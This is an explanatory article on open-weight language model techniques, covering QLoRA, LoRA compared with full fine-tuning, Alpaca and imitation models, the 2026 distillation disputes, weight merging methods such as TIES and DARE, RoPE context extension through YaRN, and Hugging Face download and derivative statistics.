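With a 32-bit scale for each block of 64 weights, the scales would add half a bit per weight. Double quantisation compresses them, much as llama.cpp's K-quants do. It stores each scale in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 scales:

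$$\frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} = 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

This saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

Paged optimisers handle the brief peaks in memory use that long training examples cause. When the GPU runs out of room, the program moves Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory, then fetches them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues report no slowdown at a batch size of 16 but did not measure this systematically.

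At 4.127 bits per weight, LLaMA 65B takes up about 34 GB, and Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took up about 5 GB and a typical set of adapters only 26 MB, so putting adapters on every layer added little memory. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B this way, but they could with adapters on all the large matrices.

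The group named its best models Guanaco and reported that the largest reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, but warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy. Their more durable finding, from training over 1,000 models, was that the choice of data mattered more than its quantity. Training on 9,000 good conversations made a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from a collection of academic tasks. The method has stayed in use longer than the models they applied it to. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to biology with a single commodity GPU.

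### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate, or step size, in each case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that used the same rate for both would be unfair to one of them.

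When learning rates were set properly and every layer had an adapter, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did on small and medium-sized datasets. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even at a higher rank that gave them as many parameters. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity and, in some tests, when each update averaged over a large batch of examples.

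The first limit is how much information an adapter can store, which can be roughly calculated. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could memorise roughly 1.4 billion tokens. This is ample for teaching a model to follow instructions, but far too little for the trillion tokens on which Meta trained the smallest LLaMA.

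Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers, needs far less capacity because each attempt yields only about one bit of information. The company's experiment used 10,000 competition maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for the same model has 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning. LoRA also needs only about two thirds of the computation per pass that full fine-tuning does, because it skips the gradients of the frozen matrices.

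Thinking Machines Lab has a stake in these findings because its first product was Tinker, a fine-tuning service described in *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. The lab also measured supervised learning by prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity), and two models with the same error can differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices and found that the two methods leave them with very different structures. This may not matter to someone who wants a model that performs a task, but it may make a LoRA version a poor substitute for a fully fine-tuned model in research on how fine-tuning changes models.

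### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

Cheap fine-tuning still needs training examples. Alpaca, the Stanford model of March 2023, got its examples from a closed model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The Stanford group started with 175 tasks and human-written answers, showed some of them to the OpenAI model, and had it produce more. The resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and the fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. The group needed more than one GPU because it used full fine-tuning.

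The Stanford professor Douwe Kiela said the Alpaca team was the first to fine-tune LLaMA in this way. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," he said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

There was little evidence that Alpaca was as good as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Five student authors compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca's answers contained invented facts more often than the OpenAI model's. In one example they gave, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. They barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

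Several groups used the same method and claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected publicly posted ChatGPT conversations, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, and fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on varying amounts of them. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

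On benchmarks, however, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU, Natural Questions, which has factual questions, and HumanEval, which tests programming. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how two machine-learning algorithms differ, each with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary. Both answers look confident and well organised to a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject, but ChatGPT's is mostly right and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

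Style is easier to copy than knowledge because every training example displays it. Conversations about cooking and tax law both show how ChatGPT lays out an answer, but neither contains much chemistry. Gudibande and colleagues point out that imitation data may amount to a thousandth of the text used in pre-training, too little to supply the knowledge the base model lacks.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The same group had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and a LLaMA model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. So the "false promise" in the title applies to copying a whole model with a small, broad dataset. The paper doesn't establish how far someone could get with a strong base model and many examples of one valuable skill.

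### Distillation, from DeepSeek-R1 to the 2026 dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in January 2025, after training its large model R1 to reason at length by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. The smaller models were open-weight releases from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family.

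DeepSeek reported that the distilled models beat its attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical tasks. At least in mathematics, a confident tone could not have produced these scores, because *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader that checks only the final answer. The result is broadly consistent with the Berkeley findings. The base models were stronger than LLaMA, and the training samples far outnumbered Alpaca's, concentrated on reasoning and spelled out its steps.

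DeepSeek could distil its own model, R1, as it liked, but the dispute of 2026 concerns distilling another company's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms to train their own models. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

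Anthropic bases its attribution on network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post does not include these records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The exchange counts also do not show how much the rival models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the samples it used to distil R1 into small models. But Anthropic says that some of these exchanges had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a few well-chosen examples can teach a narrow skill.

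CNN asked all three companies for comment, but its report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), included no reply from them. Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'* quotes Elon Musk and several other critics who found it hypocritical for Anthropic to object when it had trained on other people's writing. Their criticism is about fairness and does not bear on whether the distillation took place.

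In July the White House made a similar charge about Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just announced. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable, another Anthropic model, through a platform built to avoid detection. The article also reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude conversations posted on the web. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no adequate evidence for the claim and credited K3's technical innovations.

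The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. On 9 September its commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. That month Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude without telling them, presenting the answers as Kimi's own, and later training on them, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg.

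Withholding a model's weights does not fully protect its abilities from being copied. Anyone who can buy the model's answers can try to train another model on them, and can use an open-weight model as the starting point.

### Adding fine-tuned models together

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and the difference, $\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, contains the whole effect of the training. Stanford published Alpaca as such a difference, called a "weight diff" in the project's notes, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms. Only someone who already had LLaMA could turn it into a working model. A LoRA adapter is also a difference of this kind, stored compactly.

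Differences from the same starting point can be added. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained image model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights, in a paper called *Model soups*. The average was often more accurate than the best single version, and it ran at the cost of one model. Later that year Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference $\tau$ a task vector and combined several of them:

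$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_n).$$

With $\lambda = 1/n$, this is a plain average of the models. Adding vectors for several tasks gave one model that could do them all fairly well. Subtracting a vector learned from toxic text made a language model produce less of it.

Vectors can also interfere when one task pushes a weight up and another pushes it down. TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to reduce this interference in three steps. It sets the smallest entries of each vector to zero, chooses the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. The table merges two vectors of four weights and keeps the three largest entries of each. In practice, the method may keep only the largest fifth of the entries.

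| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vector B | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B after trimming | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | − | − | + |
| TIES result | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Plain averaging almost erases the change to weight 2, while TIES keeps A's change in full and discards B's. If B's task depended on that weight, the merged model does worse on that task. TIES relies on most such losses being harmless.

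DARE, from Yu and colleagues in the same year, makes collisions rarer by deleting a random fraction $p$ of each vector's entries. It multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected total the same. Yu and colleagues found they could delete 90% of the changes from instruction tuning, and sometimes more, with little loss. Two vectors that each keep a random tenth of their entries overlap at only about one weight in a hundred.

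Adapters can also be combined, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing them as a field of its own. Averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately and then multiplying gives a different result from averaging the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, because it introduces cross terms such as $B_1A_2$ that neither training run produced.

Most of these ideas came from universities and company laboratories. Hobbyists expanded their use, largely through mergekit, a program that Charles Goddard released in 2023. It processes the models a piece at a time, so a computer without a large GPU can merge models that it could not train. The user lists the models, the method and the proportions in a short file.

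### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging fails for models trained separately, even if their architecture is identical, because the order of the units in a network is arbitrary. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of $x$ by adding $\max(0, x)$ from the first unit to $\max(0, -x)$ from the second. A second network could learn the same function with the units in the opposite order. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other, so both averages are zero, and the merged network returns zero for every input.

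Models with a common ancestor inherit the same order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to disturb it. Researchers describe this using a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the model's error. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from the same starting weights, giving each network the data in a different sequence once the two separated. If they separated at the start, the error often rose steeply along the straight line between their final weights. If they separated after a short period of shared training, the error stayed almost constant along that line. Neyshabur and colleagues found the same year that networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model also end up in a single region of low error.

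This suggests that pre-training settles much of a network's internal layout, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing features. If so, what researchers learn about a base model's internals should apply, at least partly, to models derived from it. But a level line shows only that the blends perform well, not what any unit does, and models can diverge after long enough training.

Networks trained separately can sometimes be merged even though their units are in different, arbitrary orders. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's units to match another's before averaging their weights, and this worked for some image networks. Nobody has made this routine for large language models.

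### Leaderboards and repeated layers

By early 2024 merged models held many of the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their scores on public tests, but those scores were hard to interpret. If a model had trained on the test questions, any model merged from it could score too high as well, and after several rounds of merging even an honest developer might not know this had happened. A merge could also rank highly by luck, because a developer can make a hundred merges in the time one training run takes and submit the best. If all hundred were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 points too high. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones, giving contamination with test questions as one of its reasons.

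Some entries had more layers than any of their parent models. Goliath 120B, from late 2023, interleaves blocks of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B from two copies of a 32-layer model. It removed the last eight layers of one copy and the first eight of the other, stacked the remaining 48, and trained the result further to correct the mismatch where they met. David Noel Ng, a hobbyist, reports that he topped the leaderboard in 2024 by repeating a block of middle layers in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model without changing any weights.

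It is surprising that such models work at all. A likely reason is that each layer adds a correction to a running set of activations and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers receive similar inputs and can still work when given one another's outputs. Ng's result also fits the idea that a run of middle layers carries out a procedure that sometimes works better when repeated, though a leaderboard score is weak evidence for this, for the reasons above.

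Companies that can test on data they have kept private provide better evidence that merging is useful. Meta averaged models from different training runs when it made Llama 3 in 2024. Cohere, a Canadian company, went further with Command A in 2025. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as code and mathematics, then merged them into one.

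## Extending the context window: from forum post to laboratory practice

The first LLaMA models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, which means they could take in roughly 1,500 words of English at a time. In the summer of 2023, people who had downloaded LLaMA found that they could extend the window by changing a formula in the code that runs the model, at first with some fine-tuning and soon without any. Within about two months, companies were using similar changes in their own models. Much of the work took place on public forums, so it is fairly clear who contributed what.

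### Rotary position embeddings

In attention, each layer of the model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more that key's token influences the current one. The dot product by itself ignores word order, so the model also needs some way to mark positions.

LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The program splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin. For a token at position $m$, pair $i$ turns through the angle

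$$m\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad b = 10{,}000.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector, which is 128 in LLaMA 7B. This gives 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Rotating a query and a key by the same extra angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the positions of the two tokens affect the score only through the distance between them.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. Pair 0 turns one radian per token, so it completes a full turn about every six tokens. Pair 63 needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn, so it turns less than 14 degrees over LLaMA's 2,048-token context window.

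The formula gives an angle for any position, but the model fails at positions beyond those in its training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA 7B's perplexity on a collection of books as 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. The model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was only 100 tokens earlier, a distance well within its training.

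Their explanation is that the score is a sum of waves, one for each pair. Training keeps the sum small for distances up to 2,048, but not beyond that. In a simulation, a sum that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the range exceeded 8,000 outside it. A single very large score for a distant token can outweigh the scores of all the nearby ones.

### Position interpolation

The first remedy was to divide every position by $s$, the factor by which the window should grow. With $s = 4$, position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and position 8,001 becomes 2,000.25. Rotations work just as well at fractional positions, and the division keeps every angle within the range used in training.

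A hobbyist known as kaiokendev published this method in June 2023, after several other ideas had failed, and used it to extend LLaMA's context window from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues at Meta had found it independently and learned of the blog post just before they released their paper. They had the hardware to test it more thoroughly. Ordinary fine-tuning for more than 10,000 steps had extended the effective window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. With interpolation, 1,000 steps extended it to 32,768 tokens on LLaMA 7B, where perplexity on the books fell to 6.77 because the model had more earlier text to predict from.

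Interpolation slows every pair's rotation by the same factor, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of words that are close together. With $s = 4$, for example, pair 0 separates neighbouring tokens by a quarter of a radian instead of a whole one.

### Changing the base

Days after Meta's paper appeared, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a fix in *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel. Tancik and colleagues had used neural tangent kernel theory in 2020 to show that networks struggle to learn fine detail from an input such as a single position number unless its encoding includes high frequencies. bloc97 therefore wanted to leave the fastest pair unchanged and slow only the slowest pair by the full factor $s$.

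Changing the base $b$ does both. Pair 0 has an exponent of zero, so it turns one radian per token whatever the base. The slowest pair has $i = d/2 - 1$, which makes its speed $b^{-(d-2)/d}$. The new base $b'$ has to divide that speed by $s$:

$$b'^{-(d-2)/d} = \frac{1}{s}\,b^{-(d-2)/d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b' = b\,s^{d/(d-2)}.$$

For $d = 128$ and $s = 4$, the new base is $10{,}000 \times 4^{128/126}$, or about 40,900. Pair 32, in the middle, then rotates about half as fast as before.

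bloc97 derived the formula "during lunch", changed three lines of code, and measured perplexity on 40 long prompts. LLaMA 7B could now handle 4,096 tokens without any fine-tuning, which bloc97 could not afford to try. The post also contains a probable slip. It seems to treat a factor of 600 in Meta's paper as a limit on how far positions can be stretched, but Meta's figure compares theoretical bounds on attention scores with and without interpolation. The formula does not depend on it.

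### Testing in public

Other people could check the idea immediately. In *Implement customizable RoPE*, the llama.cpp contributor jxy made the base and the position scale into command-line settings, and users began posting results. One of them, FNsi, took a 13-billion-parameter model merged from several others, halved its positions and tried ten bases at 16,000 tokens. Perplexity was 6.77 with a base of 57,200, 5.35 with 70,000 and 5.80 with 120,000. Each figure seems to come from a single stretch of text, so small differences between them mean little. jxy also reported that bases above 60,000 "didn't feel good", but admitted having no numbers to support this.

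The tests revealed a flaw in the formula. In jxy's rough measurements, a base of 40,000 extended the window by a factor of 2.6, to about 5,300 tokens, instead of by 4. The new base slows the pairs between the middle and the slow end too little. Pair 50, for example, turned through 88 degrees during LLaMA's training. With $s = 4$ the new base slows it only threefold, so by position 8,192 it has turned through 117 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. Repeating this calculation for every pair shows that the first one leaves its trained range at about 5,000 tokens, close to jxy's figure.

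Memory was also an obstacle, because the program stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For a 13-billion-parameter model at 32,768 tokens, jxy put this store at 25 GB, more than three times the size of the model's weights at 4.5 bits.

Gerganov at first held back from adding the settings to llama.cpp because new techniques were "popping up by the hour". He merged them on 15 July. One of the new techniques, from a Reddit user called emozilla, addressed the damage that a fixed scale does to short texts. It sets

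$$s = \max\left(1, \frac{\text{current length}}{\text{trained length}}\right),$$

so the model runs exactly as before until the text outgrows the original window. Each change of $s$ also changes the rotation of every earlier token, so the software has to store the keys before rotating them.

In *Work on a paper*, a message to kaiokendev, emozilla suggested a joint publication and declined to publish without kaiokendev as an author. The two later shared credit for LLongMA, a set of long-context models.

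### YaRN

bloc97 and emozilla were Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, a company that develops open models. With two collaborators, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, set out the forum methods formally and added an improved one. Its name stands for "Yet another RoPE extensioN".

YaRN treats each pair according to $r$, the number of full turns it makes within the original window. A pair with many turns has already passed through every angle, and it helps the model order nearby words, so YaRN leaves it alone. A pair that never completes a turn would reach unfamiliar angles in a longer text, so YaRN slows it by the full factor $s$. The pairs in between get a blend:

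$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma)\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma\,\theta_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r-1}{32-1} \quad \text{for } 1 \le r \le 32.$$

Peng and colleagues found the limits of 1 and 32 turns by experiment on Llama models. In LLaMA 7B, these limits leave 17 pairs unchanged, slow 23 fully and apply a blend of the two to the other 24. The table applies the formulas to five of the pairs with $s = 4$ and gives the number of tokens each pair takes to make a full turn.

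| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 251 | 89 | 63 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,270 | 2,062 |
| 50 | 8,379 | 33,515 | 25,180 | 33,515 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

The method of treating frequency bands differently had already appeared in a GitHub pull request as "NTK-by-parts". In the llama.cpp discussion, jxy had asked somebody to "explain the python code in equations", and the paper provided those equations.

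YaRN's other ingredient is a temperature $t$. The program divides attention scores by $t$ before turning them into weights, and a value below 1 concentrates attention on fewer tokens. That probably helps because a longer text offers more tokens to spread attention over. Peng and colleagues fitted the rule

$$\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1\ln s + 1$$

to the four LLaMA models. For $s = 16$ it multiplies the scores by about 1.63. In a test on 896 documents, the best temperature was much the same for different documents and for different positions within them.

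They compared the methods by extending LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, and measuring perplexity on long mathematical documents. The original model has a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Untuned, 2,048 tokens | Untuned, 32,768 tokens | After 400 steps, 2,048 tokens | After 400 steps, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
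| NTK-aware | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, only YaRN works at the full length. It differs from NTK-by-parts only in the temperature, so the temperature must account for the gap. After fine-tuning, the two perform almost equally, while bloc97's original method does worst at full length, contrary to the hope expressed in the Reddit post. The paper says that combining bloc97's method with dynamic scaling works "exceptionally well" on untuned models, but its own results show a perplexity of 5.97 for this combination at 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.90 for dynamic position interpolation.

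The largest experiment used Llama 2, whose window is 4,096 tokens. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models for 400 steps on books cut into pieces of about 64,000 tokens, then for another 200 steps with $s = 32$. The final models worked at 128,000 tokens, twice the length of anything in the fine-tuning data, with perplexities of 2.37 (7B) and 2.24 (13B). Fine-tuning the 7B model took 384 GPU-hours.

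The abstract claims that YaRN needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. The figure for steps comes from extending Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens, where YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps and position interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000. YaRN also used 2.5 times fewer tokens in that comparison, and no matched experiment in the paper shows a tenfold saving. The claim of "no downsides" is also too strong, since the extended 13B model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 55.8 to 51.9.

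### Uptake by laboratories

Meta raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for Code Llama, a family of programming models released in August 2023, and fine-tuned the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens (*Code Llama*, 2023). Peng and colleagues count this change as NTK-aware scaling, and *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) also groups it with the Reddit methods. But Meta's team justified the larger base differently, by showing that it makes attention decay less with distance. They may therefore have arrived at it independently. According to Peng and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 7B used the dynamic version of NTK-aware scaling.

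The forum's influence on shared software is easier to establish. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, credits "the Reddit users /u/bloc97 and /u/emozilla" in its code for dynamic scaling, *dynamic_ntk_scaling_rope*. llama.cpp added YaRN with default limits of 1 and 32, and *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) uses the same limits to extend its own small models. These values do not suit every model. In a blog post on the method, EleutherAI recommends a few short trial runs for each new model family, and gives a temperature rule for Mistral 7B that uses 0.07 instead of 0.1.

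Later laboratory reports that cite the YaRN paper include the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but a citation alone does not show that a model uses the method.

Open weights made the testing possible. Finding out whether a new formula for rotating vectors works means running a model with it, and no API offered the base of the rotary embedding as a setting. With LLaMA on a home computer, a person could change one constant and have a perplexity score within hours. Most of the theory, including RoPE and the frequency argument, came from academic work. Meta would also have had position interpolation without the hobbyists, since its researchers found it themselves. The strongest case for a community contribution is the step from position interpolation to YaRN, which two forum users began with informal experiments and finished as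 a conference paper.

### Nominal and usable length

A model that accepts 128,000 tokens may not use them well. Perplexity is a poor measure of this, because a model can predict most words from the last few sentences. Peng and colleagues therefore also hid a five-digit number in meaningless text and asked the model to repeat it. Their 128,000-token models succeeded 99.4% of the time. Code Llama 13B did equally well, even though its perplexity had started to rise by that length.

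Results are worse on harder tests. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), which a Princeton group revised in April 2025, reports that position interpolation, YaRN and similar methods with minimal training fail even a simple "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find a fact placed in a long document. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% figure, unless finding a number in meaningless filler is much easier than finding a fact in real prose.

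*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) argues that a model's ability to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones decays with distance, and derives a minimum base for each context length. This supports bloc97's earlier decision to raise the base, but *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* found that fine-tuning with a smaller base can also improve results on long texts. When people run quantised models at home, rounding errors can interact with the rescaled rotations and add noise that varies with position.

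The more resource-intensive method is to train on long texts directly. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains how to fine-tune on sequences much longer than the usual few thousand tokens. In its example, each step processes one sequence and takes 380 seconds. A naive implementation would need 288 GB of memory per GPU, which the guide's techniques reduce to 56 GB.

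## Who uses open weights, and how far the community's work spread

YaRN moved from a Reddit thread into shared software and company models within months, but one success doesn't show how widely people use open weights or how much outsiders have added to them. The fullest records come from Hugging Face. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, 93% had fewer than two likes.

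### What people build on open models

Uploaders can name the model they started from, which lets researchers draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this for 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, so about one model in ten is a labelled fine-tune. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but many trees are shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it (13 quantised copies and five fine-tunes), and only two of those fine-tunes have descendants of their own. About 15% of derivatives carry a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, which may breach the original terms.

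Laufer and colleagues say that merges are much rarer than other derivatives, but give no further breakdown by type. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has counts for the developers whose models people adapt most.

| Base models from | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 70% | 21% | 7% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52% | 43% | 4% |
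| Meta | 38,818 | 34% | 54% | 9% |

The dataset lists no merges for any developer, so it probably fails to capture them. It also seems to miss many quantised copies, since Levine and colleagues counted far more GGUF models. The large share of adapters is more plausible, because *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) also found that people adapt most generative models with LoRA and similar methods, though they almost always fine-tune classifiers in full.

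Weighting models by popularity changes the proportions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most-downloaded models of each week from 2020 to 2025. Quantised models made up 12.2% of those downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Models made with adapters and similar methods accounted for 8.8%. Merged models may have filled the leaderboards, but they accounted for only 1.3% of the downloads, down from 3.8% in 2023.

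### What a download count misses

Download counts are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts every request to the servers that hold the model files, so a company whose automated tests fetch a small model after each code change can generate thousands of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the tests for vLLM repeatedly download OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and in most comparisons they ignore models more than a year old. Even so, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between a model's rank by downloads and its rank by likes.

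Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. Re-uploads split a model's downloads among several accounts. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports about 33,000 downloads for the official copies of a set of merged models, and about 63,600 for other people's copies, which were mostly quantised.

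Download and derivative counts depend on the platforms and definitions used, so companies can choose the most favourable ones. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's report counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year and 151,448 derivatives, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba included other platforms. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted about 113,000 models descended from the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 that mentioned Qwen in their tags.

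In all these counts, a small number of models get most of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about 0.3% of the 851,000 they studied, had 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre's team built their sample from the 200 most popular models of each week. The typical downloaded model is small. In 2025 the median had 406 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest LLaMA, although the mean was 20.8 billion.

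### From American to Chinese base models

The early LLaMA community built mostly on American and French models. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models, found that European models, nearly all from Mistral, made up 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% that August. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was down to 11%. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

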